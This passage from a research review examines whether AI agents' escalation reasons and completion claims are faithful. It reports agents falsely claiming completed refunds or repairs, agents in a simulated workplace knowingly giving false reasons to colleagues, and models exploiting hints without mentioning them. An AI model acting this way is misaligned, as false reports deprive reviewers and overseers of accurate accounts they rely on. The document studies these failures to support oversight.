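| Sandbox lost early | 62 → 59 | 0 → 0 | 32 → 26 |

Without the reminders, none of the 83 tickets was ready, although 57 met a looser standard that still required a supported diagnosis and no invented evidence. With the reminders, 108 of 217 were ready. The published counts do not separate wrong diagnoses from incomplete forms or early handoffs, so a ticket that was not ready did not necessarily give a false reason. The monitor sent no reminders for the lost-sandbox fault, so those tickets were unaffected. Where it did send reminders, the harness supplied much of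 the evidence that made the tickets accurate. That is a good way to build a handoff, but it makes the results weaker evidence of how accurately the model explains a case on its own.

### Claims about work already done

A handoff record should also list what the agent has done, and agents often get this wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents from eight model families. The benchmark, tau2-bench, checks the final state of a database, which shows whether the agent changed a booking or issued a refund. Advani counted a failed conversation as a "false success" if the agent's last message claimed a completed action.

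Agents falsely reported success in 45–48% of the airline and retail tasks they failed. Since they failed about 22% of those tasks, roughly one conversation in ten ended with a false claim of completion. The share of failures that were reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often inferred that an action must have worked instead of checking.

In telecom tasks the figure was only 3% of failures, or 15 cases. The simulated customer in those tasks can also operate and check the system, which may discourage false claims or expose them before the conversation ends. Advani doesn't treat this explanation as established, because telecom was the only area where the customer could do this, and it also differs from the other areas in other ways.

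Advani also tested whether language-model judges could detect false successes. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The best score across five judges and five prompt styles was 0.64, and giving judges the full task specification did not raise it. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the agent had done the work.

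They also ranked honest failures as worse than false successes in most comparisons. When a false success was paired with a conversation in which the agent admitted it could not finish, the false success got the higher suspicion score only 18–30% of the time. A company that rewarded agents based on such judgements would favour an agent that falsely reports a refund over one that hands the customer to a person.

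A simple statistical detector based on word frequencies did much better, scoring 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If a company had staff to inspect 10% of conversations, the detector would find 72% of the false successes, and the best judge would find 13%. But half of the conversations the detector flagged would be false alarms, and its score fell to about 0.69 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. It recognises typical wording and does not check the database.

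Such a false claim can be worse for a reviewer than no claim. A reviewer who reads that the agent has refunded the customer has no reason to issue the refund and may focus on whatever the agent says is still open. However, Advani's figures are not an error rate for handoffs. The study sorted closing messages by their wording, and "transferring you to a human agent" counted as an honest failure whether or not the transfer was right. A message that both claimed a completed refund and transferred the customer would have matched both sets of phrases and been classed as "ambiguous", as 21% of failures were. The false claims that matter most to a reviewer may be in that group.

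Coding agents have the same problem. Advani examined 1,879 failed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments, in which the agent had recorded either success or failure in a database. The agent had recorded success in 75.8% of them. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o, and the study left out agent designs that always record success when they finish. Chen and colleagues audited 5,674 ImpasseBench runs in which agents declared a repair verified. The audit supported 37 of these claims, contradicted 17 and left the rest unresolved, so the share of false claims could be anywhere from 0.3% to 99%.

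A reviewer can settle most of these questions without a language model. If the harness records every tool call and its result, it can list the completed actions itself and leave the agent to explain what remains to be done.

### How benchmarks score an escalation

An agent can also do the right thing and still fail the test. In *MM-tau-p²* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026), judges gave contradictory verdicts on transfers for a locked SIM card. The paper tried to fix this by telling the judge explicitly that such cases must go to a person. This resolved two of the disputed cases, but three still had split verdicts.

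Switching the judge to GPT-5 created the opposite problem. It counted most escalations as successes, including some that should have been failures, on the grounds that the agent had tried everything it could. Its pass rates were up to 17 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1's for the same kind of task. That gap could easily exceed the real difference between two agents, so a ranking based on one judge may mostly reflect how that judge scores escalations.

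Fixed rules avoid this inconsistency but can be too literal. Purwar and Choudhary give the example of a check that compares an agent's tool calls with a prescribed list. The check fails an agent that enters "2+1" in a calculator when the list has "1+2". It also fails an agent that skips a lookup that became unnecessary when the customer changed their mind.

Many benchmarks have no category for a good escalation. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 102 evaluations of agent safety published from January 2025 to September 2026. It defines safe stopping as declaring a task infeasible or escalating it to a person, and then taking no further action. Only 26 evaluations treated safe stopping as a separate outcome. Another 11 did so in part, six merged it with failure, and 58 did not record it. Of the 102 evaluations, 79 did not distinguish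 running out of steps from other failures. One person did most of the coding, so individual entries may be wrong, but such errors are unlikely to reverse the overall finding.

For a lasting barrier, ImpasseBench accepts any use of the escalation tool as the right response, whatever the agent writes in the ticket. It grades the report separately and publishes an average for each. The "ready" label combines the quality of the ticket with the timing of the handoff. None of these studies reports how many correct escalations came with a wrong reason (the top right cell of the bank's table), though other tests may. This would be simple to calculate for ImpasseBench, because Chen and colleagues have both grades for every run with a lasting barrier and plan to release the trajectories. A more demanding test would plant a real danger alongside a harmless irregularity and record which one the agent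 reported.

### A reviewer who cannot be misled

Researchers know the right answer in simulated tasks because they fix conditions that vary in real work. ImpasseBench sets how often each fault occurs, so 34.0% is not an estimate of how often coding agents run out of steps in ordinary use. In tau2-bench, a language model plays the customer, and a real customer may notice a missing refund sooner or push harder for a transfer.

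The most important simplification in ImpasseBench is that nobody acts on the agent's diagnosis. In the main experiment, the run ended when the agent submitted its ticket. In the second, a script standing in for a human operator removed the planted fault after every accepted escalation, regardless of the diagnosis in the ticket. This is why agents that lost the sandbox early could complete 32 repairs without the reminders, even though none of their 62 tickets was ready. A person who received a ticket blaming the wrong folder might have changed that folder's permissions and sent the task back still blocked.

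## Tests of cause: does the stated reason name what moved the model?

In ImpasseBench, the planted fault was usually also what made the agent stop, so a report that named the fault was probably faithful as well as correct. But the bank's agent could give a correct reason that was not what made it hand over the case, and a reviewer could not detect this by checking the case file.

Some tests of explanations check only whether the evidence an agent cites supports each of its reasons, as a language-model judge does in *Loyal Agents* (2026). This can catch an invented reason, but a well-supported reason may still have played no part in the decision. To find out what caused the decision, researchers have to change something and see whether the decision changes.

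### Changing one input

In the standard test, researchers ask a model the same question twice, adding or changing one input the second time. They keep the cases where the answer moved towards what that input suggested, then check whether the model's explanation mentions the input.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) applied this design to 100 posts from a forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had clearly judged each poster to be in the wrong. The second version of each prompt added one sentence reporting that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong. If the model's verdict flipped, the added sentence was the likely cause. But the experiment sampled only one response per prompt, at a setting that lets answers vary at random, so some verdicts might have flipped without the added sentence.

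Rerunning unchanged files shows how often the agent's decision changes by chance. Suppose a bank picks 200 transfers that its agent released, adds a line to each file stating that the payee's account details changed that morning, and runs the agent again. The agent now holds 100 of them. When the bank reruns the 200 original files, the agent holds 10. If chance causes the same number of holds in both sets, the new line caused about 90 of the 100.

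Of the 100 reasons the bank then reads, 60 mention the new account details and 40 cite the daily limit. Nobody can tell which ten holds happened by chance. If all ten are among the 40, the agent named the real cause in 60 of 90 cases, or 67%. If all ten are among the 60, it named the real cause in 50 of 90, or 56%. However the ten are split, at least 30 reasons point the reviewer to the daily limit when the account details caused the hold.

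Every hold has many causes, including the bank's policies and the model's training, but a reviewer mostly wants to know why the agent stopped instead of going ahead. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites research on explanation that treats this contrast as essential, and the paired test is based on it. But each test covers only one input, so to learn how faithfully the agent reports a failed lookup, the bank would have to run another test with a different change to the files.

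### How often models name the cause

The largest recent measurement, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer and whose developers publish their parameters. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs with a written hint.

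A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the chain of thought as acknowledging the hint's influence in 69.7% of these runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor of it. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three judge models, gave 82.6%. Young compared the two methods with each other but not with human labels, so it is uncertain how accurate either figure is.

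A reviewer usually reads the agent's final message, not its chain of thought. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, therefore searched the two texts separately for words connected with the hint. The search covered 10,506 runs from the same data in which the model gave the hinted wrong answer. The words appeared in the chain of thought but not in the final message in 55.4% of these runs, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. The table compares the written hints.

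| Hint towards the wrong answer | Chain of thought acknowledges it (single judge) | Same, by keywords and panel | Hint words in the chain of thought only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose it before | 35.5% | 68.6% | 72.2% |
| A professor favours it | 53.9% | 97.3% | 38.7% |
| Question metadata lists it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% | 55.4% |
| The automated grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% | 56.2% |
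| A leaked answer key lists it | 79.4% | 88.4% | 62.7% |

The two measures for the professor hint differ by 43 points, probably because the keyword search accepted any reference to what a professor believed, while the single judge looked for reasoning that depended on that belief. A reason field can have the same ambiguity. "The branch manager has approved this payee" may be a passing remark or the whole basis for a decision.

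The last column probably overstates how much the models left out of their answers. The keywords include everyday words such as "consistent" and "source", which are more likely to appear by accident in a long chain of thought than in a short answer. The prompts also asked the models only to select an answer, so many of the answers gave no account of the hint rather than a false one. An escalation form, by contrast, asks for a reason. The differences between models are still hard to dismiss. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used hint words in 93.0% of its chains of thought and in none of its 819 answers, while Qwen3.5-27B used them in the chain of thought but not the answer in only 19.6% of runs.

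The design goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023), which added biasing cues to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers. The models followed the cues without mentioning them. Anthropic extended the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using the six types of hint that Young later adopted. According to Young, the acknowledgement rate in that study was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

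Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%. This is not evidence of progress, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the hosted model may have changed in the meantime. In the Anthropic study, models rewarded during training for exploiting hints learned to use them but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. This finding is more worrying for companies that train their own agents, because an agent rewarded only for whether it escalates could similarly learn to respond to a cue that it never mentions in its reasons.

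### Comparing an explanation with the computation

A second kind of test examines the model's internal computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum roughly, another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, including carrying the 1. Because that method also gives 95, a reader could not have detected from the explanation alone that the model had used a different one.

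*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind this result. A single unit in a language model often does several unrelated jobs, which makes its activity hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model with 30 million "features", many of which correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced one another and the answer. The trace is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

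The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers replaced its internal features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". So it had been using the state as an intermediate step, as a person explaining the answer would expect.

The method can also distinguish steps the model used from steps it made up. Claude wrote steps that matched its internal computation when asked for the square root of 0.64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but Anthropic found no trace of it. When the researchers suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it.

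This evidence can show that a particular explanation is false, which reading the text alone can't do, but it can't show how often explanations are false. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. The method captures only part of the model's computation, so finding a calculation that differs from the stated one is stronger evidence against an explanation than finding none. Anthropic reported in 2025 that people needed a few hours to understand the traces for prompts of only tens of words, while an agent may have read thousands of words before it escalates a case. A newer method in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) identifies concepts shared by a model's direct answer and its written reasoning, then removes them to check whether the answer depends on them.

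Even an accurate explanation may be a good guess. A model that has stopped a transfer can reread the file, notice the new account details and name them as the reason, just as an outsider could. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that tests based on text and behaviour cannot show whether the real cause influenced the computation that produced the explanation. An outsider is likely to guess wrong when the real cause is unusual.

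### The case for stated reasons

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test treats an incomplete explanation as an unfaithful one. Any explanation in words has to compress a vast computation, and it may leave out the hint. They took chains of thought that had failed the hint test, mostly from small Llama and Gemma models, and replaced the text with three dots. If the model's answer then changed, the written reasoning had contributed to it. The answer changed for more than 20% of these chains of thought in many settings, and for 60% in one.

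Stated reasoning deserves more trust when a model can't do a task without it, because the written steps must then contain some of what determined the answer. Von Arx and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that a chain of thought can be informative even when it is unfaithful, and Young considers his own data consistent with this. The model needed no written steps to add 36 and 59, so its later explanation could be wrong without affecting the sum. Similarly, if a model writes its reason for escalating after it has decided to stop, that reason can be wrong without affecting the decision.

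The written steps a model depends on can still be false. The trained model that filled in its own accuracy figure appears to have based its decisions on that figure, which would make its stated reason faithful but false.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to the same question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one explanation mentioned it rose to nearly 90% after 16 attempts for one model, but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints hidden in metadata or formatting, extra attempts made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign that the explanations were incomplete. But a reviewer normally gets one reason, and if it leaves out the trigger, it doesn't help to know that a sixteenth attempt might have included it.

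Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint tests will reveal less as models get harder to fool, because the tests produce data only when a model falls for the hint. Mayne and colleagues instead measured whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. If a model judges that a patient has heart disease and explains that age was decisive, a reader should be able to predict its verdict on a similar but younger patient.

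They had five other language models make such predictions with and without the explanation, and expressed the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, for example, it has risen by 6 of a possible 30 points, a gain of 20%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, even if the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation contains more than an outsider's guess would.

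But for the models in the detailed breakdown, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved, again killing the men.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that every chain of thought is faithful, and Young found that most chains of thought did acknowledge the hint. Both sets of results are consistent with explanations that are informative on average but badly wrong in particular cases. An engineer who reads a thousand reasons to find out what an agent responds to can tolerate some wrong ones, but a reviewer deciding a single transfer can't tell whether the reason given is one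 of them.

### Reasons from rules and reasons from models

Some reasons don't need these tests. If a fixed rule stops a payment and the same code writes "amount exceeds the £4,000 limit", the reason names the trigger unless the code has a bug. It can still be incorrect, as with the out-of-date limit. If the rule is a confidence threshold, the code can report the score and the threshold, but any explanation the model adds for its low confidence needs testing.

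A company loses this guarantee if the rule triggers the handoff but the model then writes the ticket from the case file. Having the model choose from a fixed list of reasons does not restore it. In the protocol by Shahid and colleagues, an agent that abstains from a decision gives a category, such as insufficient evidence, a policy conflict or the limit of its authority. They suggest that a high rate of abstention may be a sign of missing tools or unclear policies. But if the model picks the category, a count of "policy conflict" only shows how often it picked that label. The company could test whether conflicts caused those stops by removing the conflict from some of the cases and checking whether the agent still stops.

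A simple remedy is to give the ticket two entries. The harness records the rule or error that triggered the handoff, and the model adds what it noticed in the file, labeled as the model's own account. In the earlier bank example, where the fraud-screening tool timed out, the reviewer would have seen both the outage and the new account details.

### Tests close to an escalation message

Nobody appears to have published a paired test of escalation messages. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* came close by testing an agent that had to choose recipients for a financial firm's emails. Under the same pressure from a manager, the agent contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when its configuration spelled out who was eligible, and in 13 of 15 when it did not. The passage on eligibility therefore made a large difference to whether the agent held back. Yet in the refusals the paper quotes, the agent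 mainly cites doubtful records, which it had in both versions. A reviewer would find those reasons useful, but someone predicting the agent's behaviour at another firm would need to know about the configuration.

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) tested reasons that agents gave to colleagues. In a simulated company chat, four employees each had an agent to settle who would do which task. Two had said in private messages that they refused to work with a third, Bob, after repeated harassment. Their agents had instructions to keep such messages private, but another agent kept demanding to know the actual obstacle.

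Of 135 agents that tried to keep their employee away from Bob, 41 made false claims and another 66 presented a true consideration as if it were the deciding one. In 20 of the 41 cases, the agent had acknowledged in its reasoning that the claim was false. Agents rarely invented facts outright. Most false claims started from something real, such as the employee's past projects, but drew a conclusion that other evidence contradicted. A reviewer who checked only whether those projects existed would have found nothing wrong.

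In a further experiment, one employee's agent could accept a 4 p.m. appointment and then cite it as the reason for missing a meeting with Bob. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 8 of 10 runs, while three other models did so in no more than two. As a control, the researchers removed the wish to avoid Bob, and agents then usually offered to move the appointment. This shows that the appointment, though real, was not the reason for missing the meeting.

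These rates don't apply to ordinary escalations, because Taraz and colleagues tested a single scenario in which an honest reason would betray a confidence. Most agents that escalate have no secret to keep from the reviewer, but instructions can create one. As the researchers strengthened the confidentiality instruction, the share of agents that revealed the wish to avoid Bob fell from 71% to 1%, but the share that deceived nobody also fell, from 38% to 21%. Adding an order never to lie did not reduce false claims. A bank that forbids its agent to reveal how fraud checks work should therefore tell the agent that its own reviewers are exempt, or the agent may give them false reasons for escalating.

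The bank could also run the paired test on its own agent. In the invented example, the bank would need 400 extra runs and someone to read 100 reasons for each suspected trigger, but no access to the model's internal workings. The runs would have to use copies of the files and disconnected payment tools, since the agent will try to release some of the transfers.

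## Experiments on people: right advice with a wrong reason

A paired test examines only the agent, but the harm a wrong reason does also depends on the person who reads it. In the closest laboratory match to a justified escalation with a wrong reason, an AI system gives someone the right answer with an explanation that doesn't support it. The answer corresponds to the agent's decision to hold the £4,800 transfer, and the explanation to its claim about the daily limit.

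These experiments are an imperfect match for the bank case because participants receive a finished answer and can be right simply by accepting it. The bank's agent was right to hold the transfer, but the reviewer still has to find out what is wrong with it. The two situations are more alike when people reject what the AI tells them. A participant who abandons a right answer because its explanation looks wrong makes much the same mistake as the reviewer, who saw that the amount was within the limit and released the money.

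### Right labels for the wrong reasons

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, asked 160 people in the United States to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Most people know little about these styles, so participants first read a short description of each. They then classified six buildings alone, twelve with whatever help their group received, and another six alone. Of the four groups of 40, one had no AI and the other three saw the AI's label, which was always right. One of these three saw only the label, one also saw a correct explanation, and one also saw an incorrect explanation.

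OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the explanations. The preprint, *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024), includes the prompt for the incorrect ones, which instructed the model to mislead the reader by using actual elements of the image. These explanations mentioned things visible in the photograph but described features of a different style. Participants therefore could not find the error by comparing the text with the picture, but they could reopen the descriptions of the styles and check there. Similarly, the amount the bank agent gave as its reason was a real detail of the case but did not justify the hold.

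| Group | Alone, before | With the group's help | Alone, after | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Label only | 52% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Label and correct explanation | 59% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Label and incorrect explanation | 52% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The "before" column is calculated from each group's later score and its published improvement. Guessing would give 33% in the first three columns of figures.

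### Immediate errors

The label was always right, so people who had the AI's help made an error only when they chose a different answer from the AI's. Those given correct explanations rejected 7.5% of the labels, and those given incorrect explanations rejected 14.0%. A gap this large would be unlikely if the two kinds of explanation worked equally well (p = .021).

People who saw only the label rejected 12.1%, which is 1.9 percentage points less than the group that saw incorrect explanations. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = .293). Spitzer and colleagues write in their discussion that incorrect explanations reduced performance compared with advice alone, but their test does not support this. The published averages and test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of incorrect explanations from about 5 points better than the label alone to about 9 points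 worse.

A company deciding whether its agent should give reasons needs this second comparison. With the averages from the building study, the break-even calculation used earlier for the bank gives (87.9 − 86.0)/(92.5 − 86.0), or about 29%, so explanations could do more good than harm even if most of them were wrong. If an incorrect explanation really lowered the average by 9 points, about two thirds of explanations would have to be correct to break even. The experiment was too small to establish which figure a company should use, and its participants were always shown the right answer.

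The comparison between correct and incorrect explanations also has a weakness. The group given correct explanations had scored about 7 points higher before anyone saw the AI. Random assignment often produces gaps of this size, and the four groups' earlier scores did not differ significantly. But the published comparisons of performance with the AI don't adjust for those scores, so part of the group's 6.5-point advantage may have come from participants who were already better at classifying, not from the correct explanations.

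Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations considered harmful*, found a clearer effect with logic puzzles. They gave 22 master's students in artificial intelligence 19 puzzles and a simulated version of ChatGPT, which suggested and explained an answer to each. The suggestion was right for 13 puzzles, but the explanation was misleading for six of those. In one puzzle, the students had to find the word that didn't belong. The AI rightly picked "flowers", but its explanation was that the other words were colours, when they were all names of flowers.

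The students were less accurate on those six puzzles than on the seven where both the answer and the explanation were right (p < .001). A student's score drawn at random from the well-explained set would be higher than one drawn from the other set about 79% of the time. However, the two sets contained different puzzles, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference. Cabitza and colleagues report that the puzzles with misleading explanations were easier, which would mean the comparison understates the harm. But with so few puzzles, one or two unusual ones could strongly affect the result. The study also didn't test right answers without explanations, so it can't show whether a misleading explanation is worse than none.

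### Distrust or a wrong idea of the problem

Cabitza and colleagues call their result the "XAI (explainable AI) halo effect", which they define as a bad explanation making people wary of good advice and eventually leading them to discard it. Elsewhere in the paper, they say instead that students were satisfied with the explanation and failed to check the answer. Failing to check cannot by itself explain the errors, because a student who accepted a right answer without checking would have got the puzzle right.

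A misleading explanation might also cause errors by changing how people approach the problem. A student who reads that the other words are colours may start sorting the list by colour and end up choosing a different word. The student may do this without losing trust in the AI or noticing that anything is wrong. Students' confidence in their answers did not differ significantly between the two sets (p = .086), which gives some support to this account. However, with only 22 students, a real drop in confidence could have gone undetected.

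In the building study, people with incorrect explanations reported about as much trust in the AI as people with correct ones (47% and 49% of the maximum), but they rated the task as somewhat more demanding (34% compared with 28%). They may have struggled to reconcile the label with the text but not concluded that the AI was unreliable. These were overall ratings from a final questionnaire, so they don't show what anyone thought when rejecting a particular label.

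The two accounts suggest different remedies for a handoff. If reviewers mainly lose trust, the interface could remind them that an escalation can be right even when its reason is wrong. Reviewers may instead mainly adopt the agent's idea of the problem, as the bank's reviewer did even while rejecting the agent's claim. Then it would help more to have them look through the case before they see the reason.

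### Visible errors and expert readers

An obviously wrong explanation may undermine good advice more than a subtly wrong one. The evidence comes from *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), in which 136 people identified birds in photographs. The researchers recruited them through birdwatching and conservation groups and an online panel, then used a short test to divide them into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%.

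Each participant named the bird in twelve photographs. After each attempt, they saw the AI's answer and an explanation, and could change their answer. In three of the twelve cases, the AI's answer was right but its explanation was wrong, and in six others its answer was wrong. About half of the participants received explanations in words, and an incorrect explanation misdescribed the species the AI had named, for example by saying that a Cerulean Warbler has a grey head. The others saw the three photographs that the system rated as most similar, and an incorrect set included at least two birds of a different species.

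The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's answer when their own first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Among non-experts, incorrect example photographs lowered this rate by 26 percentage points, while incorrect descriptions lowered it by only 3. For experts who saw photographs, the published figures imply a drop of about 15 points.

Most people who don't already know the Cerulean Warbler can't tell that a description giving it a grey head is wrong, but a bad set of photographs is easier to recognise. In 90% of the cases with right answers and incorrect examples, the three photographs did not all show the same species. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues suggest that people noticed such mismatches and stopped relying on the AI. This is plausible, but photographs and descriptions differ in many other ways, and participants may have paid less attention to the text.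 The 26-point figure also comes from few decisions, because only 25 non-experts saw example photographs and each had only three cases where the answer was right and the examples were incorrect.

If the explanation holds for escalations, the most dangerous false reason may be one that the reviewer can disprove in seconds, like the claim about the daily limit. A vaguer false reason, such as "unusual account activity", might have kept the bank's reviewer looking for longer. But vague reasons help the reviewer less when they are true, so they aren't better in general.

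In the bird study, people accepted right advice more often when the explanation was correct, across both types of explanation (p < .001). This effect was weaker among experts than non-experts (p = .001). Experts changed their answers less often overall, so the explanations had less opportunity to influence them.

Cabitza and colleagues similarly report that misleading explanations hurt the weakest quarter of students more than the strongest quarter (p = .04), but they grouped students by accuracy in the experiment itself. A student who did badly because of misleading explanations was more likely to end up in the weakest quarter, which would produce some of the difference automatically. The bird study avoids this problem by measuring expertise in a separate test.

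In the bird study, explanation quality affected how people used right advice but had no significant effect on overall accuracy. One likely reason is that bad examples also made experts more likely to keep their own right answers when the AI was wrong, which partly offset the harm of doubting right advice. A company that measured only its reviewers' overall accuracy could overlook serious harm in the cases where its agent had been right to escalate.

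### What people learn from wrong explanations

A reviewer may handle escalations from the same agent for months, and wrong reasons could gradually teach that person false ideas about the work. Spitzer and colleagues claim to have found a similar effect in the building study. They call it a "misinformation effect", a term from psychology for how false information encountered after an event can distort people's memory of it. According to their abstract, incorrect explanations impaired "procedural knowledge", which here means the ability to classify buildings without help.

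The tests of unaided performance do not establish this. When people later worked without the AI, those who had seen incorrect explanations classified 63.3% of buildings correctly, compared with 72.5% for those who had seen correct ones (p = .085, above the usual cut-off of .05). The difference between those who had seen incorrect explanations and those who had seen only the label was 2.1 points (p = .356), or about one building for every eight participants, each of whom classified six. Spitzer and colleagues conclude in their results that the data do not support their hypothesis about procedural knowledge, which makes the wording of their abstract hard to justify.

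The correction for multiple comparisons makes the evidence look slightly stronger than it is. Testing several differences raises the chance that one will appear significant by luck, so researchers correct p-values to allow for this. Spitzer and colleagues corrected the performance tests for two comparisons, although there were three, as the uncorrected values in their preprint show. Correcting for all three would raise the p-value for later performance from .085 to about .13, and the p-value for performance with the AI from .021 to about .03, which is still significant.

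The starting scores weaken the claim further, because the 9-point gap after the AI was removed had already been 7 points at the start of the experiment. From the first unaided test to the last, the group with correct explanations and the group with labels alone each improved by about 14 points, and the group with incorrect explanations improved by 11. People who received false explanations therefore still learned to recognise the styles, probably because they saw twelve buildings with the right labels.

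Spitzer and colleagues also point out that performance fell when the AI was withdrawn, and fell most in the group with incorrect explanations. The drop was 22.7 points in that group, 22.5 in the group with labels alone, and 20.0 in the group with correct explanations. Any group will do worse after losing an assistant that is always right, so the extra drop compared with labels alone, 0.2 points, is what would indicate harm from false explanations.

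These results don't rule out that wrong explanations harm learning. With 40 people in each group, the true difference from labels alone had to be about 14 points or more for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The confidence interval runs from 9 points better than labels alone to 13 points worse. The experiment would probably have missed a loss of 5 points, which would matter to a bank that depends on its reviewers' judgement.

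The evidence of harm is somewhat stronger for how well participants could describe the styles. At the end of the study, they described each style, and ChatGPT scored the descriptions against the reference text. Its scores agreed well with those of two human raters. People who had seen incorrect explanations scored 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for people who had seen only labels, a difference that was just significant after correction (p = .046). Their scores were not significantly different from those of the group with correct explanations (p = .104) or the group without AI (p = .241).

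Only one of the three results was significant, so the support is modest, especially as the group with correct explanations also scored slightly below the group with labels alone. When the researchers adjusted for workload, trust, experience with AI and how useful people found the system, none of the AI groups differed significantly from the group without AI. Participants with low scores may have repeated false claims from the explanations, or they may have written vague or incomplete answers.

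A more direct test would count how often people repeated the specific errors they had been shown. If GPT-4o had told some participants that a feature of Art Deco identified a building as Art Nouveau, researchers could check whether those participants later listed that feature under Art Nouveau more often than others did. Spitzer and colleagues have published the participants' answers, so this would not require a new experiment if the explanations each person saw are also on record. If people who saw an error made it clearly more often than those who didn't, that would justify the comparison with the misinformation effect much better than a general score does.

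Reviewers often have to describe their task to others as well as do it. A reviewer might continue to judge transfers well while telling new colleagues that most holds are about daily limits. The colleagues would then learn a false rule without having seen the cases that would correct it. The building study gives some reason to look for this problem, but its participants spent about 15 minutes in the session and never taught anyone else.

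### From explained answers to escalated cases

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a newer experiment that is closer to a handoff in some respects. Participants see a claim, an AI system's verdict on whether it is true, and how certain the system is. Some also see an explanation of the verdict, some an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and others neither. All participants then choose between using the verdict and doing more research. An explanation of uncertainty resembles the reason an agent might give when it escalates a case because of low confidence.

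People who choose more research also say whether they think the AI is wrong or need more information. In a study of escalations, that question would help separate reviewers who have dismissed the agent's judgement from those who are still investigating. But the experiment varies whether the AI's verdict is right, not whether its explanation is right.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) examines an AI system that sometimes declines to give advice. One group of participants makes six decisions with such a system while another group receives advice every time, and two further decisions show how readily each group accepts advice afterwards. The paper argues that people always interpret missing advice through some explanation of why it is missing, so researchers cannot study the missing advice separately from the explanation. Reviewers probably interpret an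 escalation without a stated reason in the same way. The experiment compares abstaining with always advising, so it can't show what happens when the explanation for abstaining is false.

The studies with wrong explanations also leave out reasons that are only partly right. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that earlier work has not established how human understanding changes as an explanation becomes more or less correct. That open question covers incomplete reasons. A reader who checks one will find it true and have no cause to distrust it. The harm may then come entirely from where the reason directs the reader's attention, an effect that none of the three experiments with right answers isolated.

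Those experiments also did not test whether faithfulness matters. Spitzer and colleagues called an explanation incorrect when it did not fit the style the AI had named. In the bird study, the system chose the example photographs by its own measure of similarity, so photographs of the wrong species may have accurately reflected that measure.

To test escalations directly, researchers would give reviewers closed cases in which investigators had established the fault. Each case would also contain a harmless irregularity, like the out-of-date limit. One group would be given the fault as the agent's reason for escalating, another would be given the irregularity, and a third would learn only that the agent had escalated the case. The agent would not suggest a decision to anyone. The researchers would record whether reviewers found the fault, which parts of the file they opened, and how long they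 took. Some cases would need to have no fault, or reviewers would soon learn to keep searching until they found one.

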